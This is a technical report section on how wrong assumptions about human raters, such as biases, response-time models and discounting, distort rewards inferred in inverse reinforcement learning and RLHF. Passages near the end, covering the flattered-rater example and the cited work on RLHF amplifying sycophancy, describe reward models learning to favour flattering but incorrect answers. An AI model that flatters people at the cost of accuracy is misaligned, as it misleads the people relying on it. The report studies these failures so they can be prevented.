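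Nobody believes that raters consistently pick what they like less, but choice data can't rule it out, even with response times. A developer could change the drift from $r(A) - r(B)$ to $r(B) - r(A)$ and reverse the sign of every reward, and the model would predict the same choices and response times.

Armstrong and Mindermann also offer a partial answer. People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient. Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the need for such assumptions, because something as trivial as the order of the questions can change the answers.

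A more practical reply is that no developer relies on simplicity alone. Assuming that raters usually pick what they like better rules out the first and third explanations. The second remains, and it is close to the usual assumption in reward modeling that raters want whatever they pick. The main point still holds, because developers need an assumption to settle what the data can't. How much harm a slightly wrong assumption does is a separate question.

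### What a wrong assumption costs

Most research on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a person's rewards from their actions in a task such as driving. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the better an action is, the more likely people are to take it. The Bradley–Terry model applies this assumption to choices between two options.

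Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, such as short-sightedness and over-optimism, because nobody can assign biases to real people or look up their true rewards. When the algorithm inferring rewards from the simulated behaviour wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to see a larger one. The algorithm infers from this that the larger reward is hardly better.

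Modelling the biases wrongly did much more harm than the biases themselves. An algorithm with the right model often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half of what there was to learn. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

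Response-time methods also use raters' mistakes and hesitation to infer how strongly they prefer one option over another. A rater who always picked the better option instantly would reveal only the order of their preferences. The inference works only if the developer has roughly the right account of why people hesitate.

A developer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In their simulations, the median loss from such errors was zero, but a few cases led to large losses, and in the worst ones the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. A rater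 who compares two chatbot answers but skips the later parts, as de Langis and colleagues' annotators tended to, is choosing between the openings rather than the full answers.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a very inaccurate reward. For any assumed model and any dataset of continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

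The construction gives the person a quirk that affects only the actions in the dataset. In the example, a person with a particular kind of reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to act within a tiny interval around the recorded action. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But the recorded action is now almost proof of that reward, and an algorithm that doesn't account for the quirk will miss this.

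This construction is impossible with only picks between two options, but recording response times makes it possible because they are continuous. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. That seems right, because the quirk has to match the exact data the developer happens to collect.

Their second result is more encouraging. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model of it. Then

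$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant $c$ describes how sharply the likelihood of any action curves as the reward weights change. The bound requires this curvature to be at least $c$ everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity.

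The bound is linear in the squared error, so if the model is 100 times closer to the truth, the reward is only guaranteed to be 10 times closer. The constant factor $2/c$ matters even more. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature at a reward difference of $u$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.25 for a tie but only 0.000045 for a difference of 10. If differences that large are possible, $2/c$ is at least 44,000 and the bound is practically useless.

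Response times improve the curvature, but they also add more ways for the model to be wrong. With a boundary of 1, a reward difference of 10 corresponds to a drift of 5, and the average curvature is then about 1,100 times as large with response times as without. The strict condition still fails, because a single very fast answer has almost no curvature. But on the other side of the inequality, the model has to describe the whole distribution of response times as well as the choices.

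Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play incorrectly inferred where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually blended its behaviour into the assumed model. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model got closer to the players' behaviour.

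This test was favourable because the blend moves straight towards the truth and the reward is a single number, the position of the pad. A developer who corrects for reading time but leaves the boundary wrong takes a less direct path, and two errors that used to cancel may no longer do so.

### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between reward weights. Two rewards with tiny weights can be close together even if they rank everything in opposite ways, and multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far away without changing how it ranks anything. They instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that equals 0 only when two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving identically.

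By this measure, an error in the assumed amount of noise is harmless, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. A wrong boundary is also harmless when rewards are estimated from the ratio of choice to time, as long as the rater's true boundary is the same for every comparison. The scale of the rewards does matter in RLHF, because doubling them all halves the relative weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

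Even a small error about how much the person discounts the future can make the inferred reward very wrong. Suppose a reward function subtracts 90 points now and adds 100 points one step later. For someone who values the next step at 0.9 of the present, the two amounts cancel, so they have no effect on behaviour and can't be inferred from it. At 0.91, they leave a gain of 1 point. The amounts could also be 90 million and 100 million, which would still cancel at 0.9 but leave a gain of 1 million at 0.91. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount rate can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. The same holds for errors about what the person's actions lead to.

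They also prove that, under any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a bad inferred reward. This is less serious than it sounds, because the result arises partly from cases where two opposite rewards are both tiny. Such rewards produce nearly the same random behaviour, but a person with tiny rewards has little at stake.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse extends the concern to RLHF, which assumes that labels reflect the reward apart from random noise. Skalse argues that we shouldn't trust a method unless it is reasonably robust to errors in such assumptions. The theorem about discounting doesn't apply directly when raters compare two finished answers, because they aren't planning ahead. It is more relevant when raters judge one step of a long task and have to imagine the rest.

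### Newer work on raters

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) deals with raters who misjudge what the system will do next. Suppose an ideally trained system would take an action 10% of the time, but raters overrate that action because they expect too much of the system. By the paper's formulas, overrating it by one unit of noise raises the probability to 23%, and overrating it by three units raises it to 69%. The bound on the damage grows with this increase, so small misjudgments do little harm.

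Other recent papers relax the assumption that a rater has one fixed way of deciding. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning, and points out that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of rationality treat their behaviour as constant over time. Raters who speed up with practice are a mild case of such learning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for setting the assumed rationality separately for each response. Methods that set it for a whole scenario give less weight to everyone who answered a question that tends to elicit bias, including those who avoided the bias. But setting it for each response requires judging which responses are biased, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

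Sometimes no reward fits the choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in which raters prefer $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time, $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time and $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, but a Bradley–Terry fit still produces a set of rewards. The fit gives one pair of answers a lower average reward than the other, although a summary of the actual preferences between the pairs favors the first pair. The drift-diffusion model also ties each preference to a difference in rewards, so adding response times would not solve this problem.

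### Testing the drift-diffusion model

For one rater and one pair, the shape of the boundary determines whether slow answers are less accurate than quick ones. The test by Fudenberg and colleagues allows a boundary of any shape and checks whether any drift-diffusion model with a fixed drift could have produced the data.

Let $p(t)$ be the share of answers at time $t$ that go to A. If the boundary at that time is $b(t)$, the log-odds of A are $2v\,b(t)$. The mean evidence at the moment of stopping is still the drift multiplied by the mean time. Together, these two facts give

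$$v^2 = \frac{1}{2\,\mathbb{E}[T]}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(2p(T)-1\big)\log\frac{p(T)}{1-p(T)}\right], \qquad b(t) = \frac{1}{2v}\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}$$

With a constant boundary, the first formula becomes the older estimator in which the boundary cancels.

The resulting drift and boundary always reproduce how often each option was picked, so choices alone can't show whether the model is wrong. The test therefore compares the distribution of recorded response times with one simulated from the fitted model. With several pairs, the theory also requires that every pair give the same boundary and that the drifts add up across pairs.

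Fudenberg and colleagues tried the single-pair test only on simulated data. The table shows how often the test rejected the drift-diffusion model at the 5% level, given 1,000 answers on one pair. In the last column, the simulated rater accumulates no evidence and has the same chance of answering at every moment.

| Boundary shape allowed in the fit | Data: constant boundary | Data: falling boundary | Data: no accumulation |
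|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight line | 6.0% | 14.0% | 98.0% |
| One change of slope | 6.0% | 10.4% | 69.6% |
| Two changes of slope | 10.6% | 9.4% | 28.2% |

A good test would reject about 5% of the time wherever the allowed shape can match the true one, and close to 100% of the time in the last column. The test does well with simple shapes. With the most flexible boundary, it misses the rater who doesn't accumulate evidence 72% of the time, although the paper describes its ability to detect that rater as good. It also rejects a true drift-diffusion model about twice as often as it should, and these false rejections rise to 17% with 250 answers.

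The rater without accumulation has the same mean choice and mean time as a drift-diffusion rater with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1. The ratio of mean choice to mean time is therefore 0.5 for both, so no method based on this ratio could detect that the first rater isn't accumulating evidence.

Few developers could run this test, because preference datasets rarely have even 250 answers on one pair. Pooling answers from different people would mix their drifts, which also makes slow answers less accurate. Another obstacle is non-decision time, which includes reading time. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that if it varies randomly, nobody can separate its distribution from the shape of the boundary without further assumptions.

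Studies that fit boundaries to people's choices and response times disagree about whether those boundaries stay constant during a decision. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) reports that changing boundaries fit better than constant ones for every participant, under every model it compared. Most participants' boundaries fell over time, but not optimally. The paper also cites a large comparison by Hawkins and colleagues in which constant boundaries fit most participants better. The shape probably depends on the task, so a developer can't safely take it from someone else's experiment.

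### Slow errors, fast errors and the estimators

The next table shows what happens when a developer wrongly applies the simple model, with a constant boundary of 1, to a rater whose average drift is 1. In the second row, about half the answers arrive while the boundary is near 1, and the rest after it has dropped to about 0.5. The last column uses $w(t)$, the weight that Echenique and colleagues designed for raters who disagree.

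| The rater's actual process | Least accurate answers | Estimate from choices | Ratio of choice to time | Average using $w(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boundary falls from 1 to 0.5 | Slow | 0.71 | 1.23 | No guarantee |
| Drift is 0 on half of the occasions and 2 on the others | Slow | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Evidence starts at 0.5 or −0.5, equally often | Fast | 0.71 | 1.00 | No guarantee |

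The weight $w(t)$ loses its guarantee in the second and fourth rows because its derivation requires choice and time to be independent for each drift. In the third row, the weight corrects for the mixture of drifts, as it does for raters who disagree, while the ratio gives slow occasions too much influence. The ratio is still correct in the last row because the average starting point is central.

A falling boundary distorts comparisons between pairs. The ratio equals the drift divided by an average of the boundary at the times the rater answers. For a drift of 4, nearly all the answers come before the boundary has moved, so the ratio is about 4. A preference four times as strong as the one in the table would therefore look only 3.2 times as strong. The quadratic and orthogonal losses have the same error. The formula from Fudenberg and colleagues returns the correct drift of 1 in the second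 row, but it needs the accuracy at each response time, which requires many answers on the same pair.

In both the second and third rows, slow answers are less accurate, but the ratio is too high in one and too low in the other. A developer who finds slow errors in a dataset therefore can't tell from them which way to correct the estimate.

### Predicting the rater and misreading the rater

In all of these failures, the model describes behaviour badly, and better data can in principle reveal the problem. A model can also predict behaviour very well and still wrongly treat a habit, a temptation or a systematic error as something the rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is only about this second kind of failure, because they assume the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

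Suppose a rater compares a flattering answer that contains a mistake with a plain, correct one. On reflection, the rater values the correct answer more by 1. But flattery pulls the rater the other way by 3, so the drift is 2 in favour of the flattering answer. With a boundary of 1, the rater picks the flattering answer 98% of the time and takes 0.48 time units on average. The drift-diffusion model fits this rater perfectly and would predict the rater's future choices and times well. But it gives the flattering answer a reward 2 higher than the correct one, when it should be 1 lower. Choices and times depend only on the sum of the value and the pull, so no amount of such data can separate them.

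Clithero and others found that adding response times improved predictions of unseen choices. This is therefore evidence against the first failure but not the second. In this example, response times would make matters worse, because the quick answers would make the developer more confident in the wrong reward.

Raters may not have a stable preference to infer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. Annotators did not detect swapped preferences, and reward models learned from the resulting label errors with no visible change in standard measures of model quality.

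Removing a few bad raters would not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how inconsistent each annotator's judgments were within a theme and compared the result to a random baseline for that annotator. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of unreliable people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a rater's labels may shift during the work as conditions change the rater's state, and proposes auditing datasets for such shifts.

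### Remedies

One remedy is to assume less. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) starts from the set of all rewards that fit the data under a given assumption. A strong assumption, such as that the person behaves optimally, leaves a smaller set than a weak one, but the set may exclude the true reward if the assumption is false. Further feedback, such as response times, can narrow the set without a stronger assumption about the original data. For response times, though, using them requires a separate assumption about how people decide.

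The running tally in *Time will tell* and the rankings in ResponseRank also assume less than the drift-diffusion estimators do, and the tally still works when the boundary falls. But neither method would help with the flattered rater, whose quick choices nearly all favour the wrong answer.

Developers can also test the assumed model on held-out data. Accuracy on new choices is the weakest test, because many wrong models pass it. Predicting response times for new pairs is harder, and so is predicting the drift for A over C from comparisons of A with B and B with C. These tests can reveal that a model is wrong before anyone trains a system on its rewards, but they can't separate the rater's habits from their values.

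To separate those, a researcher needs cases where the right answer is known independently. Berlinghieri and colleagues had them because people had learned how much each option paid. A developer could similarly plant mistakes in otherwise good answers and check whether the inferred rewards rank the correct versions higher. If a flattering tone reversed the ranking, the developer would have measured the effect of flattery. This works only for qualities with a standard everyone accepts, such as factual accuracy. For matters of taste, someone still has to decide which of a rater's choices to count as mistakes.

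A more ambitious remedy is to learn the model of the rater from data instead of specifying it by hand. According to Hong and colleagues, a 2019 study tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge. Much larger datasets are now available. In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment.

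A model like Centaur could reduce the first kind of failure. It could also simulate a rater that doesn't follow the drift-diffusion equations, which would be a harder test for the estimators in this report than most simulations so far. But it predicts choices without separating the values and biases behind them. A developer with a perfect version could predict everything a person does but would still need an assumption about what the person wants, like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer.

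In the research agenda for its Alignment Project, a funding programme launched in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute notes that raters have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. It asks cognitive scientists how to design the judging process so that raters' systematic errors don't end up in the trained system. *Aligning to Illusions* suggests having raters state their confidence and checking how well it matches their accuracy. It also suggests having them compare several answers in a tournament that exposes inconsistent choices, or write down their criteria before they choose. Writing down the criteria first would change what a response time measures, because raters would have done part of the deciding before the clock starts.
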